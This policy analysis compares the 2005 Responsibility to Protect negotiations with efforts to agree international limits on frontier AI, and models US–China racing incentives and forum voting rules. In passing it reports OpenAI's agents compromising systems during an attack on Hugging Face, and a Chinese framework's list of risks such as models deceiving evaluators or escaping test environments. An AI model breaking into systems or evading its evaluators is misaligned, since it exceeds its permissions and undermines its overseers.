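| Summit draft, 3 June 2005 | Peaceful means appear insufficient | A "shared responsibility" to take collective action | Council should take criteria into account | No mention |
| Summit draft, 10 August | Peaceful means are inadequate and the state is "unwilling or unable" | A "shared responsibility" to take collective action | States should keep discussing them | Permanent members invited to refrain |
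| Summit draft, 6 September | Wording in dispute | "Shared responsibility" or "prepared" to act, in dispute | In dispute | In dispute |
| Final text, September 2005 | Peaceful means are inadequate and authorities "manifestly fail" | "Prepared" to act, case by case | None | None |

### What each group of states feared

*Constructing the Responsibility to Protect* (Pollentine, 2012), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with diplomats and on internal British government messages, is the most detailed account of the negotiations. Open opponents of the norm included Egypt, Algeria, India, Pakistan, Cuba, Venezuela, Jamaica, Belarus and Iran. China and Russia would have been happy to see no mention of it.

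Many developing countries, especially former colonies, saw the norm as a new name for intervention by powerful states. Egypt's ambassador said it would "allow the strong to judge the weak" (quoted in Luck 2009, *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect*). Some governments feared for their own survival, while others governed well but did not want a few powerful countries to decide when to invade.

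The United States had almost the opposite worry. Its ambassador, John Bolton, wrote to other members on 30 August that neither the UN nor individual states had a legal obligation to intervene. He wanted Washington to be free to stay out of a crisis and, in some cases, to act without the Council's permission. Luck concludes that both rich and poor countries were defending their sovereignty. Poor countries wanted to control what happened on their territory, while powerful ones wanted to control their own decisions.

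China and the United States both opposed criteria for the use of force, but for opposite reasons. China worried that a list of conditions would help states justify interventions outside the Council, while the United States did not want a list to limit its choices. Both argued that nobody could set such rules in the abstract. Russia expressed some support for criteria, though few diplomats thought it was sincere. Britain and France were more flexible, but no draft after 3 June went beyond calling for further discussion of criteria, and the final text omitted that call.

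The veto proposal had even less chance of being adopted. American and British diplomats told Canada's ambassador, Allan Rock, very early that it was "not going to happen". The proposal entered the August draft at the request of one state, probably Switzerland, Peru or Costa Rica, and was dropped within five weeks.

### The concessions

The supporters focused on the many nervous governments in the middle. They limited the norm to four crimes that no state would publicly defend. Jean Ping, the General Assembly president who oversaw the talks, later called this the breakthrough and credited Pakistan's ambassador with suggesting it. The June draft listed the crimes once, but the final text repeats the list so often that nobody can plausibly stretch the norm to cover an election dispute or a natural disaster.

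Negotiators also raised the threshold for collective action from a government being "unwilling" to protect people to a "manifest" failure to protect them. To show that a government was unwilling, other states would have had to judge its motives. A manifest failure is supposed to rest on clear evidence of what is happening, although the Council still has to agree that the evidence is clear.

The most important change for the permanent members replaced a "shared responsibility" to take collective action with a statement that states were "prepared" to take it. British officials, who supported the norm, objected when the August draft gave the international community an "obligation" to use even peaceful means, and negotiators changed the word back to "responsibility". China insisted most strongly on the phrase "case-by-case", which assured all five that no event would automatically require them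 to act.

Developing countries got a promise of help for states under stress, a reference to regional organisations and a commitment that the General Assembly would keep discussing the norm. *International Responsibility as Solidarity* argues that this emphasis on assistance made agreement possible but had a drawback, because the original debate was largely about governments that kill their own people, and assistance is a poor answer to that problem.

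African support made it harder to dismiss the norm as a Western project. The African Union's founding treaty, which Egypt and Sudan had both signed, already gave the organisation a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Rwanda campaigned for the norm and supplied the language on preventing atrocities and incitement. The United States asked to remove the reference to incitement because of its free-speech tradition, but did not insist. South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, told other African diplomats that they would not find blood on the streets of Toronto, so the issue was about them.

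Canada was the norm's main sponsor throughout. It gave up influence on other Summit issues to concentrate on this one, and Rock spent months answering individual governments' objections. Former prime minister Paul Martin doubted that there would have been any agreement without Rock.

### How much the consensus meant

The norm was a small part of a large package that covered development, terrorism, human rights and the UN's management. All 191 member states were negotiating, and every item needed consensus. On 17 August Bolton proposed about 700 changes to the draft. Twelve days later the talks moved to a core group of about 30 ambassadors, who went through the most contentious subjects line by line.

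Alex Bellamy, a leading scholar of the norm, argued that Bolton's intervention destroyed a consensus that had already formed. Pollentine disagrees, because the August draft still contained language that most states would never have accepted. Britain's UN mission reported on 22 August that the "real negotiations" were only then beginning, which supports Pollentine's view.

The crowded agenda helped the norm, because ambassadors spent so much time on other disputes that few fought hard over it, and lower-level diplomats settled most of its wording. The negotiators still had not finished on 13 September, the day before the leaders met, so Annan and Ping removed the remaining disputed passages and presented the document on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. It no longer mentioned disarmament. India had still objected to the responsibility to protect at this late stage, but it did not block the whole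 agreement.

"Unanimous endorsement" therefore means that no state was willing to make the Summit fail over these paragraphs. That is much weaker than 191 governments each deciding to support the norm, and Pollentine calls the result more "cosmetic" than transformational. But the negotiators kept this subject even though they were prepared to cut others entirely. As Luck points out, the concessions must have made a difference.

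The agreement was also more specific than it might have been. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* describes it as both a licence to protect more people and a "procedural leash" on intervention. Critics who call the agreement toothless tend to overlook its limits on intervention, which many states valued most.

### From Resolution 1674 to Libya

The Security Council reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139 in April 2006, in Resolution 1674 on protecting civilians in armed conflict. That August it cited them again when it approved a UN force for Darfur, in western Sudan, but it invited the Sudanese government to consent. Sudan refused, and the force did not deploy as planned. The Council had endorsed the norm but would not override a government accused of the crimes the norm covers.

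In January 2009 Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, issued *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, a report that divided the norm into the state's own duty, international assistance and a timely collective response. Later that year the General Assembly held its first debate on the subject and agreed by consensus to continue considering it.

The norm faced its hardest test in Libya in early 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking an uprising and advancing on Benghazi. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution referred to the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population, but not to any responsibility of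 other states to use force.

NATO's air campaign began as a defence of civilians and continued until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi in October. Russia, China, Brazil, India and South Africa complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect people into one for regime change. Western governments replied that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi could still attack them. The Commission had warned in 2001 that the aim of such an operation should be to protect a population, not to defeat a state.

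Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011, and several more later. Both cited the intervention in Libya as a reason. The intervention probably made them more suspicious, but Russia also had an ally and a naval base in Syria, and might have used its veto anyway.

### Brazil's counter-proposal

In November 2011 Brazil proposed a companion norm, the "responsibility while protecting". States would have to exhaust peaceful means before using force, keep the force proportionate and avoid causing more harm than they prevented. The Security Council would monitor how states carried out its mandate.

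Most of these conditions were close to ones that the Commission and the High-level Panel had proposed and negotiators had removed in 2005. After Libya, some of the states most nervous about intervention saw what they had lost. The Summit text contained no agreed criteria, so opponents of the NATO campaign had little to judge it against.

The United States and its allies feared that the proposal would slow military operations or make them impossible. Brazil softened its demand that states try each peaceful measure in strict sequence, and after a year or two it largely stopped promoting the proposal. It never persuaded the Council to adopt a monitoring procedure. Still, Brazil had argued about how to apply the norm without rejecting it, which is the less damaging kind of dispute according to Zimmermann and colleagues.

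### The divided vote of 2021 and later debates

The consensus in the General Assembly broke in May 2021, when members voted on whether to make the norm a regular item on the Assembly's agenda. The resolution passed by 115 votes to 15, with 28 abstentions. China, Russia, Egypt, Cuba and Indonesia were among the opponents, and India abstained.

The 115 votes in favour came from about 60% of the membership, but the other states did not all oppose the norm. The resolution was about the agenda and annual reports. Indonesia, for example, said it supported the responsibility to protect but saw no need for a permanent agenda item. China's position is harder to interpret. According to *Responsibility to Protect Turns Ten*, China had told a General Assembly dialogue that the responsibility to protect was a "prudential norm" and had accepted force as a last resort.

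For the norm's twentieth anniversary in 2025, the Secretary-General reported that atrocity crimes had increased despite the unanimous commitment to end them. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2025) records speeches on behalf of 99 countries, many of which reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139. Ghana said the norm faced "a crisis of confidence", which it blamed on poor implementation rather than the norm's ideals. Venezuela, speaking for a group of states that often oppose Western policy, attacked double standards over Gaza.

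The next debate, on 6 July 2026, was smaller, with speeches on behalf of 89 countries. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) reports that 20 speakers, representing 68 states, raised the issue of double standards, particularly in relation to Gaza and the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Most of those who discussed the Security Council criticised its failure to act, and many blamed the veto. Proposals for voluntary restraint in using the veto are still circulating, 25 years after the Commission made its own.

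Eleven speakers in 2026 mentioned the risks of new technologies, including AI. South Korea warned that these technologies were changing how people incite, plan and commit atrocities, and asked the UN office responsible for preventing genocide to adapt its early-warning methods.

### Did endorsement change conduct?

Supporters saw the 2005 text as a major break with the past. Wheeler (2005), in *A Victory for Common Humanity?*, thought the endorsement might prove the most important source of hope from an otherwise disappointing Summit. *Responding to Mass Atrocity Crimes* (2011), written soon after the Libya intervention, quotes the historian Martin Gilbert's description of the norm as the most significant adjustment to sovereignty in 360 years. By 2025, UN bodies had referred to the responsibility to protect in more than 215 resolutions.

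Resolutions mainly record what diplomats say, so a more useful test of the norm is whether outsiders behaved differently in a crisis after 2005. Supporters often cite Kenya, where more than a thousand people died in violence after the election of December 2007. Annan led a mediation effort with strong international support, and the rivals agreed to share power within two months. But African leaders had good reasons to mediate anyway, so it is hard to know how much difference the norm made.

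*The Responsibility to Protect* (2023), a reply to Bellamy subtitled "Growing Pains or Early Promise?", objects that of the situations he examined, only Kenya erupted after the 2005 Summit. The worst violence in Darfur came before the summit, so Darfur is poor evidence that the norm failed to prevent atrocities, though the world's response after 2005 is still a fair test of whether the norm helped stop them.

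Kyrgyzstan offers evidence for both sides. When ethnic violence broke out there in 2010, campaigners invoked the norm to demand action. Russia and the United States, the two powers best able to intervene, helped to organise humanitarian aid, but neither would send troops to protect civilians. Their conduct apparently had not changed, but an article published by the Carnegie Council concludes that expectations may have been changing.

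The increase in atrocities does not prove that the norm is useless, since there might have been more without it. But the question is unusually hard to settle because the concessions that secured unanimity removed from the norm's wording most of the standards for measuring compliance. A government that commits genocide clearly violates paragraph 138, as it would violate older law, but a Security Council member that does nothing can say it considered the case and decided against action, which paragraph 139 permits.

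At most, the record shows that the norm gave governments and campaigners a common language, made some failures more embarrassing and probably helped to justify action where powerful states were already willing. There is little sign that it persuaded a permanent member to act, or to allow action, against its own strong interests.

### An analogy with limits on AI

The responsibility to protect concerns violence by people, so it is only an analogy for red lines on AI. The most useful parallel is that states kept the general principle but removed the criteria, the restraint on the veto and almost anything that might have triggered a duty to act. Drafters of an AI agreement should expect similar pressure to remove numerical thresholds and any provision that takes effect automatically once a model crosses one.

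Who sponsors a norm may matter as much as how it is worded. African support helped answer the charge that rich countries had invented the responsibility to protect for their own purposes, and some developing countries have a similar suspicion of "AI safety". Finland and Norway, which launched the Call for Control, would probably gain more from a sponsor that shares this suspicion than from several more European signatures. Offers of technical help could also win support, as assistance did in 2005, provided they do not replace the limits.

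An AI agreement would have less existing law to build on. Genocide and war crimes were illegal long before 2001, so leaders could endorse the responsibility to protect while insisting they were accepting nothing new. No treaty yet forbids a company from building a system that can copy itself. Governments had also seen Rwanda and Srebrenica, whereas the worst outcomes that AI red lines are meant to prevent have not happened.

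The burden would also fall differently. Almost any government could promise not to commit genocide without changing its plans. Limits on AI would first affect companies and a few leading states, chiefly the United States and China, which would have to give up something they are building or want to build. Most other countries could endorse the same limits while giving up almost nothing.

In one respect, AI red lines require less of states than the 2005 agreement does. The weakest part of that agreement concerns how states should respond to crimes in other countries, which may mean risking their own soldiers. A red line mainly requires governments and companies to refrain from something themselves, as paragraph 138 does. That is usually easier to promise, but the promise has to come from the states that were most successful in 2005 at protecting their freedom to decide for themselves.

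## How states' interests decide which limits they accept

In the 2005 negotiations, powerful states mainly feared what a general rule might later require of them. Governments considering limits on frontier AI also have to think about their rivals, because a government that gives up a dangerous but useful capability may hand the advantage to one that keeps it.

### A model with two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs are invented, and each combines wealth, security and danger in one number. Each state gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. A state that restrains alone gets 0.

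| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

The outcome depends on how much a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. If it gains 4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because the state gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

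Now suppose that racing carries its own danger, such as losing control of a system or starting a war by accident, so that racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2. Each state then prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back.

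More generally, if the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is *T*, the required probability is 1/(4 − *T*), as long as *T* is below 3. It is 67% when *T* is 2.5 and 33% when *T* is 1.

Evidence of danger lowers *T*. The attack on Hugging Face is an example, because OpenAI's agents also compromised some of its own systems.

Verification changes *p*, a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 40% likely to show restraint, so it plans to race. Inspectors then visit the rival. They always clear a state that is complying, but they miss 30% of cheats. A clean report raises the estimate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69%, and restraint becomes the better choice. If the inspectors missed 80% of cheats, a clean report would raise it only to about 45%, and the state would still race.

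Inspections and scientific reports on the dangers of AI are poor substitutes for each other. In a single round of this game, no inspection could persuade a state to accept limits if it expects a payoff of 4 from racing. A scientific report may not be enough for a state that accepts that the dangers are real but distrusts its rival.

Some evidence of danger doesn't change a state's incentive to race. If the rival's racing would harm everyone equally, a state facing a racing rival loses the same amount whether or not it races too. Its payoff might fall from 1 to 0 if it races and from 0 to −1 if it doesn't, but racing would still be better by 1, and the required probability would stay at 50%. A government can therefore be very frightened of AI and still race. It is more likely to stop if it believes its own systems could hurt it.

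### What the model leaves out

Real agreements usually involve more than two parties. If a state faces seven rivals, each independently 90% likely to show restraint, the chance that all seven will is 48%. Adding parties to a treaty may make it fairer, but each additional capable party could also defect.

States also meet repeatedly, so two states can sustain restraint if each threatens to race forever once the other does. A state that races first then gets 4 once and 1 every year afterwards, while restraint brings it 3 every year. Restraint is better if next year matters more than a third as much as this year. But the threat works only if the loser can still retaliate. Donald Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. A leader who believes that one victory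 settles the contest has little reason to fear later retaliation.

Governments may care about their position relative to rivals as well as their own payoff. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 2 points to a government, but it counts each point its rival gains as a loss to itself of more than a third of a point. Racing is then its better choice whatever the rival does, even though racing is dangerous. This concern with relative position may be the most serious obstacle to limits between the United States and China.

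The model also treats each state as a single actor, although companies build the systems and politicians disagree. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council in September for shared international rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding verification later. Extensive testing requirements would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet, so their support is partly self-interested.

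### Reputation and insincere promises

Many scholars think a payoff table leaves out how governments form their preferences, including through the persuasion and concern for reputation that Finnemore and Sikkink describe in their "life cycle" of norms.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 even though a ban would leave it with much less test data than the United States. It had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, against more than a thousand by the United States. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Social States* (2008) that Chinese leaders signed partly because holding out would have damaged China's image as a responsible power.

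However, China did not ratify the treaty. This fits a more cynical view, that states endorse norms they do not mean to keep. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In a 2002 study of human rights treaties, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that ratification was sometimes associated with worse conduct, perhaps because joining relieved pressure on governments to change.

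A state can also keep a promise sincerely because doing so requires no sacrifice. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

These accounts overlap but suggest somewhat different behavior. A state that wants restraint and fears cheating should ask for precise wording and inspections. A state protecting its image should care most about who is watching. A state that plans to cheat should prefer vague promises that nobody can check. Vague wording does not necessarily mean a state plans to cheat, though, because honest governments also use it when they cannot agree.

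### The United States

The United States leads frontier AI, so it would give up more than any other country under a common limit on capabilities. Its officials usually talk as if racing served the country best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI talks with China, said that America "must stay ahead" and that its companies' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The United States had earlier been one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

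The administration prefers to leave most limits to the companies, as in Trump's September agreement with technology executives. A voluntary code suits a country in the lead because it gives neither China nor the UN any say over American developers, and those developers can drop a promise that starts to help a competitor. But a promise that companies can abandon overnight should do little to convince China that the United States will restrain itself.

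Two of the largest developers had asked for international rules, so the US government is not simply doing what they want. Bessent told a congressional committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they govern. Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China* reports that he wanted more open models instead.

Trump's position changed during the autumn. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. By 20 November he was announcing "joint guardrails" with China because the technology might be "too super". He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

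Nobody outside the White House can be sure what changed. Trump had recently replaced the White House's cyber director after growing technology outages, and voters from both parties had opposed unrestrained data-centre building, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested to AFP that Trump's confidence that America is ahead also gives him more room to approve talks. But Chan said an arms control treaty for AI remains "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

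American politicians also disagree about the payoffs. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If a treaty depends on one administration's view of the AI race, a new administration may abandon it after the next election.

### China

China publicly asks for more international governance than the United States does. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role and describes talks with Washington as an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American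 companies.

A UN process suits China, which is second to the United States in AI, because it would give China many likely partners and constrain American companies as well as its own. But a freeze on frontier development could make the American lead permanent, so China has reason to prefer general principles to numerical limits.

China's signatures fit that explanation. It signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, but not the Seoul ministerial statement or the Call for Control, the two texts that mentioned thresholds. These are only five texts, though, and China may have had other reasons for not signing those two.

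The Chinese government appears to take some of the risks seriously at home. In the Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that a Chinese standards committee's AI safety framework lists risks from models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. The framework calls for developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. They let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but do not place an independent evaluator inside a company while it builds a model.

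Xi Jinping's favourite formula is that AI must always remain "under human control". It improves China's image while committing the country to very little. On the day Trump attacked "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China can gain such coverage without accepting an inspection.

A strict rule on military AI would require China to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A commander who must wait for a human to review every recommendation loses some of that speed.

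### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made several commitments on AI since 2024, but some of the most striking appear only in American officials' remarks.

The White House account of the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima in November 2024 includes the statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the account, the two leaders also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and noted that their countries had co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the General Assembly. The United States probably gave up little by agreeing to the nuclear statement, because it had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in such decisions.

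Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as the title of Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) suggests.

In September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Washington for trade talks just before Xi's state visit. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry later said that He Lifeng and Bessent would lead a new AI dialogue and had already held its first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

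Both governments then published the outcome in similar words. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two agreements. This makes the incident channel the best-documented commitment of 2026.

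The US and Chinese accounts differ on terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to write "AI". If the two sides cannot agree on what to call the subject, they may also struggle to agree on what counts as an incident.

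Neither government's announcement defined the term or identified who would answer a call. In comments to AFP, investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent mentioned possible subjects for the dialogue, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

The channel between the United States and China does not limit what either country may build, but it could be useful even if it is poorly defined. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into other systems, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. A quick explanation through the channel could help if Chinese officials believed it.

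On 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement, and does not mention guardrails or military AI.

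The American side made stronger claims the next day, when Trump announced the "joint guardrails" without describing any. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) instead used "minimum guardrails", a phrase that neither government is known to have published.

Bessent's description of an understanding on military AI varied within one CNBC interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

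The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the other two might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because a person who starts an operation and then leaves the targeting to a machine is still involved in it. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

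| Meeting | Published by a government | Known only from officials' remarks | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, Nov 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further | AI's role in warning and command systems |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No signed agreement on AI | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Washington, Sept 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Possible subjects for the dialogue (Bessent) | What counts as an incident, and who responds |
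| Shenzhen, Nov 2026 | Xi's call for coordination and human control | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | The guardrails themselves, and the words "major" and "involved" |

The model explains the pattern fairly well. Both governments have reason to fear that an AI, even their own, could start a war, so letting AI launch a major attack probably has a payoff below 3 even if the rival holds back. Bessent drew nearly the same distinction when he told CNBC that human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition", and treated the race to build better AI as a separate matter that America had to win.

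It is also possible that neither government gave anything up. According to Frudd, the United States was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Nobody has suggested that the Shenzhen understanding will change those plans. If both armed forces already intended to have a person approve major operations, the understanding describes existing policy. It could still matter if it discouraged a later government from changing that policy.

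The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two experts' suggestions for how the governments could make these promises more precise. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed these proposals.

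The United States is trying to slow China without slowing itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China wants the United States to loosen such controls and could make that a condition of accepting limits on AI. The United States would then have to decide whether to give up an existing advantage in exchange for a limit it could not yet verify.

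### Middle powers

Most middle powers have no frontier developer to restrain, but an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory could still harm them. A limit on frontier models would protect them while requiring them to give up little, so it is unsurprising that Finland, Norway, Canada and similar countries have led the recent appeals.

Countries that hope to build their own AI industries have more to lose from limits on AI. France, home of the developer Mistral AI, did not sign the Call for Control at its launch. But the United Arab Emirates, which has large AI ambitions, signed it, so this kind of self-interest does not explain every country's decision.

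Several close American allies stayed out of the Call at its launch, but others, including Germany, Canada and Australia, signed, so fear of offending Washington does not fully explain states' choices either. Some governments may see no conflict between signing and good relations with Washington, since the Call asks them only to explore an institution.

Middle powers can somewhat change the larger states' incentives, through control of key supplies as well as conditions on market access. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. If a middle power used this leverage, the United States or China could retaliate, and a country acting alone would bear most of the retaliation.

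Middle powers also risk having the two leading states decide for them. Trump described the guardrails as something he and Xi would do, "the two of us". A bilateral deal would probably concentrate on the dangers those governments pose to each other, and might do little about AI systems that manipulate voters in Canada or disrupt hospitals in Norway. A middle power that wants protection against such harms has reason to seek a wider agreement, even if the first version is weak.

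### Developing countries and the nuclear bargain

The developing countries that compare "AI safety" to nuclear non-proliferation are thinking of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose bargain is openly unequal.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

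The bargain has probably made the world safer. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. States without nuclear weapons also benefited from knowing that their neighbours had renounced them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states made much more precise promises than they received. Inspectors check whether they divert nuclear material to weapons, but Article VI sets no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm. American and Russian arsenals have shrunk enormously since the Cold War, yet all five recognised nuclear states still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning these weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

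Civilian nuclear technology also became harder to obtain. In 1974 India, which had stayed outside the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries coordinated stricter controls on nuclear sales. In 2008 they exempted India, which had still not joined the treaty. To a country that had joined and complied, the exemption looked like a reward for staying out.

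Pakistan made this kind of complaint about AI at the Security Council in September 2026. Its foreign minister said that keeping human judgment and control was the top priority, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The minister accepted the norm's central purpose and objected to how other countries might use it.

Pakistan is not a typical spokesman for developing countries. It built nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is a founding member of China's new AI organisation. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control that same week. Developing countries differ in wealth, alliances and technical ambition, and many have had little chance to state a position.

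Events since September have given them more reason for concern. On 20 November, Trump said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. If he carries this out, countries without their own computing power will depend even more on systems in the United States. Those countries would then face a limit presented as a safety measure alongside a restriction that the US government imposes for commercial and strategic reasons.

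Developing countries may also need capable AI to protect themselves. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his company was under attack, the safeguards on closed American models blocked it from using them for defence. It used an open Chinese model instead. A ban on releasing open models like that one could prevent some attacks but leave a poorly funded hospital or ministry with fewer ways to respond.

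Developing countries have a weaker bargaining position on AI than they had on nuclear weapons. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, dozens of states could plausibly have built a bomb eventually, so their promise not to was valuable. Few developing countries could train a frontier model soon, so their promise not to is worth little to the United States or China. They can still offer votes, markets, energy and sites for data centres.

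Developing countries would have reason to insist that their benefits begin when the limits do. A separate fund like the one António Guterres proposed would repeat the weakness of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if donors could delay payment indefinitely. An agreement could instead suspend some of the developing countries' duties whenever the promised computing power, training or access to models did not arrive. The leading states would dislike that condition, but it would give them a reason to deliver what they promised.

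## How voting rules and the choice of forum shape the outcome

A government that dislikes a proposed limit can block it in some forums, but in others it can only vote against it and decline to join. In October 2026, Russia was one of five states that voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed with 163 votes. A month later, at a conference in Geneva where every party had to agree, Russia held up progress on the same subject for a week and helped limit the outcome to two more years of talks.

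### Who can block a text

| Forum | Who can block | What the output is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus body | Any participating state | Reluctant powers have accepted the text, usually after weakening it |
| General Assembly | More than a third of the states voting, on important questions | A recommendation with wide political support and no legal force |
| Security Council | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven of the fifteen members together | A decision can bind every UN member |
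| Treaty made by willing states | Usually nobody, if the negotiators can vote | A treaty that binds the states that join |

Consensus is hard to reach in a large group, even when each member is unlikely to object. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, has 128 parties. If each independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none would object is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. If each had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of consensus would be less than 8%. Under a two-thirds vote, a text would pass about 98% of the time even if each party had a 25% chance of voting against it.

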